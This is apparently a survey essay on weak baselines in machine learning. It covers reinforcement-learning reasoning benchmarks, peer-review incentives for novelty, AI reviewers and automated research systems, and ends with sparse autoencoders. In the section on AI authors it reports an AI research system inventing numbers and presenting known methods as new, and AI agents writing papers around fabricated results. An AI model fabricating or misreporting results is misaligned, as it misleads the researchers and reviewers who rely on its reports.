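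| Model, AIME'24 | Published score | Retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Gain over 28.7 in that retest | Retest by Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 8.3 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's gain almost disappeared on retesting, but probably not because of a weak baseline. Its developers reported a final score of 46.7 and gains of 10 to 15 points, so their baseline must have scored at least 31.7, which is higher than the retested baseline. The new model's reported score was inflated by about five questions out of 30.

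Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3. This conclusion may be slightly too strict for AIME'24, where the gain is about 2.6 times its standard error across the ten runs. But those runs all used the same 30 questions, so they do not show whether the gain extends to other questions, and on the next year's exam it was only 1.7 points. DeepScaleR still gained 8.0 points on that exam and was the only model in this group with robust improvements across the tests.

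Results were better for models that had received less training beforehand. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three reinforcement learning methods raised this to between 76.5 and 79.4. These are real gains, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9, so whether the methods look successful depends on which of the two models is the baseline. Open Reasoner Zero, a method applied to a related Qwen model, did beat the instruction-tuned version on five of six tests. Training on worked solutions from larger models also brought gains that held up.

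### The missing fifteen points

*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, focuses on low baselines in seven papers that had attracted attention on social media. It compares each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official score or the score from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the published baseline was so much lower that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model when tested properly. This check is not independent of the Hochlehnert study, since Prabhu was a senior author of both.

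In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several deliberately poor ones, such as random rewards. They reported a starting score of 49.4 on MATH-500, which is 14.9 points below the 64.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

| Reward used in training | Published gain over 49.4 | Final score | Gain over 64.3 |
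|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The higher baseline cuts the gain from correct rewards by about half and the gain from random rewards by more than two-thirds, and it eliminates the gain from rewarding the format. Rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong, brought it almost exactly to the score that the untrained model achieves in a better test, which suggests that the original baseline was missing many points because of answer formatting.

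The last column mixes two test procedures, and a better procedure might raise the trained models' scores too. For correct rewards, this seems to matter little. The three methods that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested gained 12.2 to 15.1 points under a single procedure, close to the 14.2 in the table. There is no such check for the random rewards. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their comparisons are not fully fair, because official scores may come from prompts that include worked examples, while the papers tested their trained models without any. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

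*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same team, addresses the issue of prompts. The original paper used the model's official default prompt, so its low baseline did not come from ignoring the developer's advice. In the follow-up, using a passage of meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default, and also beat the prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The follow-up reports that the team's results hold across several prompts, and warns that such sensitivity to the prompt makes baselines from different papers hard to compare.

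Their paper is also unusual because it used random rewards to warn that gains on Qwen models come too easily, rather than promoting them as a method. It advised researchers to test other models too. The low baseline made the random rewards look more effective, but the model's sensitivity to prompts supports the warning. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the abstract. It still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but now states that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

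Later work suggests that fixing the baseline is only part of the solution. Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each question. It correctly answered 58% of the questions in MATH-500 but none in the newer AIME'25, probably because it had seen many of the older questions before. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a benchmark's practice questions gives almost the same score as training on its test questions, so the benchmark cannot reliably measure further progress. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well a model is already matched to the task.

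### The same fault across machine learning

Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), reviewed 107 survey papers that examined how researchers evaluate methods in different parts of machine learning. Inadequate baselines were among the recurring problems, and they appeared well beyond search and recommendation:

- On networks of linked items, logistic regression, a simple classifier, performed about as well as neural networks once researchers had chosen good input features, and ran orders of magnitude faster.
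- On tables of clinical data, it matched deep networks designed for sequences.
- In the reconstruction of three-dimensional objects, simply retrieving a similar known shape beat the state of the art.
- In several simulated control tasks, a slightly modified random search outperformed many deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

Liao and colleagues describe unequal tuning budgets as a common failure, often combined with unequal network designs. In metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together, newer methods had used better networks and more tuning than older ones. Once researchers equalised both, the best methods differed only marginally.

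Gains from small programming choices can also be mistaken for gains from a new idea. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that succeeded TRPO, came with several refinements, such as better initial settings. Adding these refinements improved performance more than switching from TRPO to PPO did. PPO still outperformed TRPO when both or neither had the refinements, but by less than a comparison of PPO with them and TRPO without them suggested.

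The review shows that the problem is widespread, but it gives no overall rate. It covers papers that examined evaluation problems, and fields with sound baselines probably attract fewer such papers. However, Liao and colleagues report surprisingly little damage from years of reusing the same test questions, which many researchers had feared would make scores on popular benchmarks meaningless.

### What a failure rate leaves open

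Neither McGreivy and Hakim's 79% nor Chandak and colleagues' figure can represent machine learning as a whole. The 79% is the clearest figure, but it covers only papers that claimed before April 2023 to beat a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. McGreivy and Hakim chose a field they knew well and already had doubts about, and they may have missed papers with few citations. Chandak and colleagues chose papers for their popularity, and surprising claims are probably more likely both to become popular and to be wrong.

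Auditors also have to judge how weak a baseline must be to count as a failure. If they accepted any comparison with an efficient solver, whatever its accuracy, the failure rate in the fluid papers would be 33%. Baselines counted as weak include both those that change which method wins and those that only exaggerate a real gain. For example, the network still won in three of McGreivy and Hakim's ten reruns.

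A high rate of weak baselines also does not establish their cause. McGreivy and Hakim attribute comparisons with inefficient solvers partly to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise and to a shortage of good benchmarks in numerical analysis. They attribute comparisons at unequal accuracy more to researchers' freedom to choose what to report, combined with a preference for positive results. In their view, careers in this area depend on the presumption that machine learning is useful for science, which discourages researchers from publishing evidence against it. They base this explanation on their knowledge of the field and did not measure motives.

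### Whom the errors favour

The direction of the errors is a better clue, because carelessness alone would produce some mistakes that hurt the new method. In the fluid papers, the comparisons that broke the equal-accuracy rule almost always set a slow, precise solver against a faster, less accurate network. Chandak and colleagues likewise found baselines that were too low.

This argument is weaker than it looks because McGreivy and Hakim applied their rules only to the 76 papers that claimed a win. A team whose mistake made its network look slow might have corrected the mistake, dropped the project or left speed out of the paper. Such selection could make most published errors favour the network even if every author was honest.

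Some errors also favour the new method for technical reasons. Researchers who train a network on a solver's output already know how long that solver takes, so its running time is the easiest to quote. In the reasoning papers, a test that penalises badly formatted answers lowers the untrained model's score more, because training teaches the format. Either error can happen without any desire to make the new method look better, although such a desire could explain why nobody looked for it.

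Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores for the new models themselves with their own retests. Eight published scores were too high and six were too low, and on average they were about 2 points too high. On AIME'24, six of the seven were too high. Different test procedures can explain errors in both directions, but they don't readily explain why the largest errors favoured the new models.

The effort needed to avoid an error is evidence of its cause. At least 41 of the 60 failing fluid papers broke the equal-accuracy rule, which the researchers could usually have followed by rerunning a solver they already had on a coarser grid. That takes little computing power and no knowledge of rival methods, though it does require realising that the comparison is unfair. In one paper, the researchers evidently did realise this, since they admitted that their comparison was "not exactly fair".

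Three other papers are harder to explain by difficulty or ignorance. Their authors reported a stronger baseline in the results or an appendix, but based the claim in the abstract on a weaker one. Three papers out of 76 are too few to explain the general pattern, but they show that some authors emphasize a weaker comparison even after doing the work for a stronger one.

Kochkov and colleagues claimed a speed-up of 40 to 80 times for a neural solver of two-dimensional turbulence, but members of the same group later tested a similar approach against a stronger baseline and reported "little potential" for improving on traditional spectral solvers. By July 2023 the original paper had 429 citations and the later paper had eight, although the later one had had less time to collect them.

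## What reviewers reward: new methods, record scores and simple results

The incentive explanation for weak baselines assumes that reviewers prefer a new method with a clear gain to a known method that works well. If they accepted both equally readily, an author who tuned the baseline and found no gain could publish the tuned baseline instead. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that inexperienced reviewers ask for new architectures, and Rendle and colleagues attributed the poor MovieLens baselines to reviewers' preference for novelty, but neither group measured that preference.

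In public conference reviews, complaints about novelty predict a paper's score better than any other kind of complaint. The evidence that reviewers specifically want new methods or record scores is weaker.

### Warnings to reviewers

In 2020 Anna Rogers, a natural language processing (NLP) researcher, criticised reviewers who reject papers for falling short of the state of the art. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* cites her argument that a record score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid contribution. It also suggests that the habit persists because a busy reviewer can stop reading after finding one reason to justify a low score, and the lack of a record score is easy to spot.

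Conference organisers gave similar advice. *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), written for a leading NLP conference, told reviewers not to accept a paper just because its results were better or its mathematics looked sophisticated, and not to reject one for falling short of the state of the art. It acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had overemphasised record scores. *Reviewing Advice*, written for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), added that reviewers should not reject a paper because its method is simple, since the field's goal is not to design the most complex method.

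Organisers probably wrote such rules because some reviewers were doing what the rules forbid, but the rules do not show how often this happened. In 2023, ACL still reported many complaints about reviews that criticised papers for things that were not weaknesses. In LMU's *Comment 265*, an anonymous researcher advised anyone who wanted an ACL paper accepted to use the latest neural models and report state-of-the-art results. This is one person's opinion, and that person may have had a paper rejected.

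In *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) collected examples of lazy thinking, the field's term for dismissing a paper by a rule of thumb instead of analysing it. They labelled 500 passages from 2022 reviews. The most common type was a demand for extra experiments without a proper reason, followed by complaints about a lack of novelty and about language errors. Two reviewers counted a lack of novelty against methods they accepted as working. One conceded that a method improved results but called it incremental and "not an eye-opener", and the other described an approach as "still useful but not very novel".

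The collection cannot be used to estimate how common such remarks are, because GPT-4 first selected passages that looked like lazy thinking. The labels are also uncertain, since the two main annotators reached an agreement of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with improved guidelines and worked examples. A complaint about novelty may also be correct. The reviewing guidelines discourage broad claims that a result is not new when the reviewer gives no references, but it is good reviewing to name the earlier paper.

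Published papers also give evidence of what the field values. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) analysed highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. She identified 67 values that authors invoked to present their work favourably. Performance was the most common, building on past work was second and novelty was sixth. This ranking fits state-of-the-art chasing better than a preference for novelty alone. However, these papers had all passed review, so they show how successful authors present their work but not how reviewers treated papers that presented it differently.

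### What predicts a low score

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used these reviews to relate reviewers' comments to their scores. They sampled 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into fixed categories. They then used a statistical model to predict from these categories, and from the length of the comments, whether the reviewer's initial score was low, just below the borderline, just above it or high. The weights below show how much each category mattered to the prediction. A dash means the category was not among the strongest predictors.

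| Subject of the comment | Weight as a weakness | Weight as a strength |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Methodology and soundness | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Motivation | 0.20 | – |
| Writing and presentation | – | 0.23 |
| Results | – | 0.19 |

Complaints about novelty have the largest weight and praise for it has one of the smallest, so reviewers seem to treat novelty more as a requirement than as a merit. That gives authors good reason to add new components that do little, as Lipton and Steinhardt described.

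The table gives less support to the idea that reviewers demand record scores. Praise for results carries about the same weight as praise for novelty, and the list includes no complaints about results, such as marginal gains. However, authors usually submit papers in which the new method wins, so few reviews show how reviewers treat a method that loses.

Complaints about experiments come second, and weak or missing baselines are among the most frequent of these. Reviewers therefore do care about baselines, but they can object only to faults they can see, such as a missing or outdated baseline, and not to hidden ones such as poor tuning.

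Authors can fix some faults after reviewers object. At ICLR, authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores. In 2025, 56% of the papers whose average score rose during this stage were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose score stayed the same. Rebuttals that offered evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025), a study of more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, also found the rebuttal decisive. An author can run a missing baseline in time for the rebuttal but cannot make a known method new. In the author's-choice model, this lowers the penalty *F* for a weak baseline, since an author may be able to fix the problem when reviewers notice it and still be accepted.

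These are correlations, and a language model assigned the categories. The predictions were also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the prediction model scored 0.49 with all the information and 0.43 with only the length of the comments, so what reviewers wrote about added little. Reviewers may also decide that they dislike a paper and then call it "not novel" because that is the easiest explanation.

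### Contribution, novelty and general approval

Reviewers' numerical scores can be analyzed without a language model to interpret text, but they raise a similar problem. ICLR asks reviewers to rate soundness, presentation and contribution, and to give an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how reviewers in 2026 combined the three scores into the overall rating. Contribution was by far the strongest predictor, although soundness and presentation also mattered.

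A careful test of existing methods is also a contribution, so contribution ratings show what reviewers reward only to the extent that we know what reviewers count as a contribution. The three ratings also rise and fall together. A reviewer who likes a paper tends to rate everything about it more highly. In Kargaran and colleagues' data for 2024 and 2025, papers accepted as posters, the most common form of acceptance, scored 0.40 points higher than rejected papers on contribution, 0.36 higher on soundness and 0.32 higher on presentation.

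Kitch and Shah also found that reviewers weigh the criteria differently from one another. They estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined their ratings the way the community does on average. So even if reviewers as a group reward contribution, the few who read a particular paper may not.

ICLR's 2022 and 2023 review forms asked separately about technical and empirical novelty, which came closer to distinguishing new methods from new findings. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each measure, using only papers whose reviewers largely agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted whether it was accepted in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. Papers that all reviewers considered low in novelty were almost always rejected.

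Empirical novelty predicted decisions at least as well as technical novelty, which suggests that a new finding can count as much as a new architecture. But picking the extremes makes any relationship look stronger, and the study concludes that reviewers' novelty scores can't in practice be separated from their view of a paper's overall quality. The figures therefore don't show whether reviewers reward novelty or tend to call good papers novel.

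Reviewers also often disagree about what is new. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, examined 182 ICLR submissions whose reviews discussed novelty at length. Reviewers of the same paper reached similar conclusions about its novelty 62.8% of the time. Papers that prompt long discussions of novelty are probably harder to judge than most, so reviewers may agree more often about other papers.

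This disagreement matters more when more papers are near the cutoff for acceptance, because one reviewer's doubt about novelty can decide whether such a paper is accepted. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that the number of papers under review at ICLR grew eightfold between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, and that ratings increasingly clustered near the cutoff through 2025. In their simulations, the chance of rejection for a paper that belonged in the top tenth rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027.

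### Do reviewers punish new ideas?

Experiments on research proposals seem to show the opposite. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Because assignment was random, this can't be explained by the harshest evaluators choosing the most unusual proposals. Liu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that exploratory work is hard to recognise.

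Distinguishing method novelty from idea novelty could reconcile this with the ICLR results. A new technique in a familiar framework is easy to judge because the reviewer knows the task, the usual benchmarks and the scores to beat. An unfamiliar question or approach lacks these reference points, so its value is harder to see and its risks are more obvious. Reviewers might therefore reward the first kind of novelty and penalise the second. If so, an author's safest paper would have a modest new component, a standard benchmark and a clear gap over the baseline, and this is also the kind of paper that a weak baseline helps most.

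The available data only partly support this account. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), NLP researchers rated proposed research ideas before anyone had carried them out. Their overall scores correlated at 0.725 with their novelty ratings and 0.854 with their excitement ratings, but only 0.097 with their feasibility ratings. If reviewers disliked new ideas, the correlation with novelty should have been negative. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel.

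Individual reviewers can be just as favourable to unusual work. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes an ICLR 2026 reviewer who praised a paper for its novel approach, including its use of historical archives, and called it "so unlike most of the ICLR paper I've seen in recent years".

The studies may also conflict because they measured novelty differently. Boudreau and his co-authors measured it from unusual combinations of keywords in the proposals, independently of the evaluators' opinions, while the other studies asked people how novel the work was. Someone impressed by an unfamiliar proposal may call it novel, while someone unimpressed may call it vague or unrealistic. Novelty ratings would then correlate positively with approval even if unfamiliar work did badly on average.

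A third difference is that funders judge a proposal before it has results, so an unusual idea is riskier for them than for a conference, whose reviewers can already see whether it worked. Medicine may also differ from machine learning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure both kinds of novelty independently of the reviewers, in accepted and rejected papers from one field.

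The most important case for baselines is a paper showing that a known method, properly tuned, does as well as newer ones. Such a paper has no new technique, and most reviewers would see no new idea in it, but its finding may still be new and important. ICLR used to ask reviewers about empirical novelty, which at least gave them a place to credit such a finding.

### The complexity premium and the case for negative results

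Two position papers argue that reviewers undervalue this kind of work. In one, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers give complicated work extra credit, a "complexity premium", and that the incentive favours "bigger and more complex" over "cleaner and truer".

The passage that defines the premium cites no study, and his own examples of good practice partly count against it. He describes three well-known lines of work that began with a simple idea, including mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples. These successes show that simple ideas can get through review, but not how many similar papers reviewers rejected. Testing for the premium would require pairs of papers with equal results and different complexity, and the ICLR data do not include a measure of complexity.

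Karl and colleagues make a related case for publishing negative results. They distinguish two types: a new method failing to beat the state of the art, and an established method turning out worse than expected. They think the second type is better regarded and published more often, and it would include most of the retests in recommendation and search. They are mainly concerned about the first, because researchers who abandon a failed method without reporting it leave others to repeat the attempt.

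Publishing more papers of the first type would remove some of the pressure to use weak baselines. An author whose new method only ties with a well-tuned baseline could publish that result, which may not be possible now. This would shrink Δ*P* in the author's-choice model. Karl and his co-authors also argue that unusual ideas earn little credit unless they improve performance, so researchers avoid projects that might fail. If that is right, a novel idea needs a record score to succeed, but a score improvement can succeed with much less novelty.

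Most of the evidence that Karl and his co-authors cite concerns the research the current system produces rather than how reviewers choose papers. One source is a review of machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, which examined 62 studies in detail and found no model fit for clinical use. Another is an analysis of online contests in which the winners' gains were sometimes smaller than the noise in the test. Both findings suggest that a better score can mean little, but neither shows that reviewers would have rejected the same papers without it. Karl and his co-authors say that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results, so they have first-hand knowledge but also a stake in the argument.

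Karl and his co-authors argue that reviewers use performance as a stand-in for qualities that are hard to judge, not that they simply ignore their instructions. If this is right, telling reviewers to look for significance will change little unless reviewers also have a practical way to recognise it.

### Changing the rules

Reviewing rules have nevertheless moved away from demanding new methods and record scores. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, has gone furthest. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and does not require novelty or a state-of-the-art result. ICLR tells reviewers that missing the state of the art is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers that originality need not mean an entirely new method, and that new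 insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable.

TMLR's criteria could help test the incentive explanation, because they change the reward for a large gap between a new method and its baselines without making the baselines easier to tune. If the explanation is right and reviewers follow the criteria, TMLR papers should have stronger baselines than conference papers on the same problems. However, authors who care about careful evaluation may be more likely to choose TMLR, which would bias the comparison. A better test would check whether baselines improved in papers that were rejected by conferences and then revised for TMLR.

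The little evidence available suggests that written guidance has a limited effect. In 2021, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main NLP conferences, adopted a list of lazy-thinking shortcuts for reviewers to avoid. According to Purkayastha and colleagues, these shortcuts still made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023. There is no figure from before 2021 to show whether the guidance reduced them, and authors have a motive to report a critical review as lazy. At ICLR, complaints about novelty were the best predictor of review scores in 2024 and 2025, despite the softer rule on record scores.

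Specific feedback seems to work better than general rules. In a controlled experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues asked people to rewrite reviews, some with the lazy passages marked and some without. Judges found the reviews rewritten with marked passages more comprehensive and easier to act on. The experiment did not test whether marking lazy passages would lead a conference to accept more papers about simple methods.

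Separate venues for unfashionable results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in NLP and machine learning had seen little activity in recent years, while a NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still running in 2023. Authors get less credit for a workshop paper than for a main conference paper, so the workshop does little to change what they choose to submit to the main conference. The refutations and critiques track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 is meant to fix this by including critiques in the main conference. It would reward people who expose weak baselines, but would not by itself reward authors for avoiding them.

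### AI reviewers and novelty

AI systems help write 17% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences, according to estimates cited in *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026). If these systems rewarded novelty less than people do, or checked baselines more carefully, they could reduce the incentive to use weak baselines. But they could also copy the preferences in the reviews and guidelines they learn from.

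*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI reviewer, condensed from the official guidance of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and TMLR. The prompt labels novelty "most important". It requires at least five online searches and caps the novelty score at 4 out of 10 if these turn up a paper with a substantially similar method. This tests whether the method is new, so a paper that gets excellent results by tuning a known method would fail. TMLR does not require novelty, so the prompt is stricter on novelty than at least one of its sources. However, the prompt also gives the AI reviewer access to the code, logs and results, so it could check how much tuning each method received, which human reviewers normally cannot do.

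Loc and colleagues compared five automated reviewers with human reviews of 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each statement about novelty, they recorded whether the reviewer considered the contribution novel. SEA, a language model trained on past reviews, called the contribution novel in 83% of its statements, compared with 62% for human reviewers. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to agree with a paper's authors. Another system, DeepReview, called the contribution novel in only 41% of its statements and not novel in 21%, and was unclear in 35%. So AI reviewers do not all share the same bias. DeepReview was the only one of the five that searched the literature, which may explain its more cautious judgments, although the systems differ in other ways.

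Experts checked the statements that the software had extracted and found that only 42% were judgements about novelty, which makes these percentages less reliable. The 21-point gap between SEA and human reviewers may therefore partly reflect differences in how they write about other things.

In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o mini pairs of conference submissions, asked which was better, and combined up to several million of these choices into a ranking. They compared the model's top papers with those that human reviewers had placed in the top categories. They measured how unusual a paper's topic was by how much its abstract differed from the most similar abstract at the same conference. At every conference, the model's top papers were less unusual by this measure than the human reviewers' top papers. The model showed this preference even though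 the prompt told it to consider novelty.

Zhang and colleagues say only that this "might indicate" a bias against new topics. The system also favoured different fields from human reviewers. It accepted 12% of ICLR 2024 submissions on learning theory, while they accepted 50%, and 56% of those on robotics, while they accepted 32%. If papers in the fields it favoured resemble one another more than papers in other fields do, that could explain some of the difference in distance. The measure also doesn't capture whether a paper's technique is new, since a paper on a crowded topic may contain a new method.

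The two studies are compatible because a system can describe most papers as novel and still prefer those on familiar topics. Liu and colleagues cite further evidence of this preference. In Machado's study of Austrian grants, GPT-4o was no more likely to choose the proposals that people had rated as more novel. Another study found that language models focus on technical validity and give novelty less weight than human experts do.

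A reviewer that gives more weight to validity than to novelty might improve baselines, provided it finds the faults. In the PRISM tests, the Reviewer2 system caught 64% of the verified serious flaws, while human reviews caught 31%. The study did not count weak baselines separately, and its list contained only flaws that some human or AI reviewer had raised. Even so, a higher detection rate would raise *c*, the chance that someone catches a weak baseline, which is one of the two main deterrents in the author's-choice model.

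### AI systems as authors

AI systems that do research could make baselines stronger or weaker. Ellington and colleagues showed that an AI model can write good simple baselines at little cost when asked to. But a system asked to produce a successful paper has the same reason as a human author to leave the baseline weak.

An early example is Sakana's AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In an independent evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues, five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. This matters for baselines because a system that fails to identify a known method will not compare its work with the best version of that method.

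Luo and colleagues audited two automated research systems and found faults in how they selected benchmarks. The systems were also open to leaks of test data, misuse of scoring measures and selection of results after the fact. Selecting results this way produces a winner's curse even when the baseline is sound, and choosing a favourable benchmark has a similar effect. The audit did not examine how well the systems tuned their baselines, so it provides only indirect evidence on that point.

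The audit also found that a checker could detect such faults with 53.7% accuracy from the finished paper alone, and with 81.5% accuracy when it also had records of the research process. Human authors rarely record every setting they try, but an automated system can do so with almost no effort. A conference that required these records could see how much tuning each method received, and this would be easier for AI-written papers than for human-written ones.

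Without such records, AI reviewers are a poor safeguard. In another experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, AI agents wrote papers around fabricated results, and some AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

### How cheap papers and quick reviews reinforce each other

Liu and colleagues describe a game in which authors choose between acceptance-oriented and exploratory papers, and reviewers choose between careful and quick assessment. The game shows how these problems could reinforce one another. It does not include baselines, but a paper with an untuned baseline fits the acceptance-oriented type well. Such a paper takes less work to produce, shows a larger gain over the baseline, and is at risk mainly when a reviewer checks carefully.

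In the numerical example, an acceptance is worth 1 to the author. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and for quick reviewers the two rates are swapped. An author's expected pay-off is the chance of acceptance minus the effort of writing the paper, which is set at 0.1 for an acceptance-oriented paper and 0.2 for an exploratory one.

| Share of quick reviews | Pay-off, acceptance-oriented paper | Pay-off, exploratory paper |
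|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Authors therefore start to prefer acceptance-oriented papers once a quarter of reviews are quick, even though most are still careful. These papers add to reviewers' workload and make quick judgement more attractive. In the example, quick judgement becomes the better choice for reviewers once more than half of authors write such papers. Above both thresholds, each group's behaviour gives the other a reason to continue.

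If everyone reviews carefully and writes exploratory papers, 65% of submissions are accepted. The rate is the same if everyone reviews carelessly and writes acceptance-oriented papers, so counting publications would not reveal the shift. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 to science and an exploratory one 1, so the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. The loss depends entirely on that assumption, and the same shift would be an improvement if acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2.

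Faster writing can push authors toward acceptance-oriented papers even if reviewing doesn't change. Suppose AI tools let an author write two such papers in the time one exploratory paper takes. Under fully careful review, the two papers are together worth 0.70 to the author and the exploratory paper 0.45, so careful reviewing is no longer enough to make exploratory work the better choice. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real conference.

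The model also suggests that a remedy might need to be large, because carefully reviewing a few more papers does not reverse the bad pattern once it has taken hold. In the example, outside reviewers would have to check more than 75% of submissions, or careful reviewers would need a reward greater than 0.2. A temporary reward can also work, but only if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed their habits to keep each other from returning to the old ones.

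Careful review on that scale would take a lot of work. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 years of work, and that restoring the previous year's number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years and improve selection only slightly. Checking only the baseline would take far less work, at least where a conference could use AI-written baselines like those in Ellington and colleagues' study.

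## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI safety research, try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. In 2023 and 2024, much of the field focused on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally standing for one concept. For more than a year, researchers mainly compared SAEs with other SAEs. In early 2025, several teams compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

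### From activations to features

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the list is hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents many more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts are active at once.

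An SAE tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design:

1. The encoder multiplies the activations *x* by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a list *z* with one number per feature. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time.
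2. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activity and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of the activations.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ⱼ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most features to zero.

The penalty also makes the SAE drop weak signals. If a concept has strength *a* in the activations, leaving it out adds about *a*² to the error, while including it in full adds *λa* to the penalty. With *λ* = 1, a concept of strength 5 is worth including (a penalty of 5 against an error of 25), but one of strength 0.5 is not (0.5 against 0.25).

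Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. Once it is trained, they typically use a language model to write a short description of what the passages that most activate each feature have in common. Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

SAEs appealed to safety researchers because they might reveal something in a model that nobody had thought to look for. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied to the LessWrong forum, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled that people had even hoped for crisp representations of concepts and, ideally, a complete breakdown of a model's activations. Marks adds that many saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a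 model computes.

### A score without an outside baseline

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers couldn't check whether an SAE had found the right features. Instead, they mostly judged how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. A common measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

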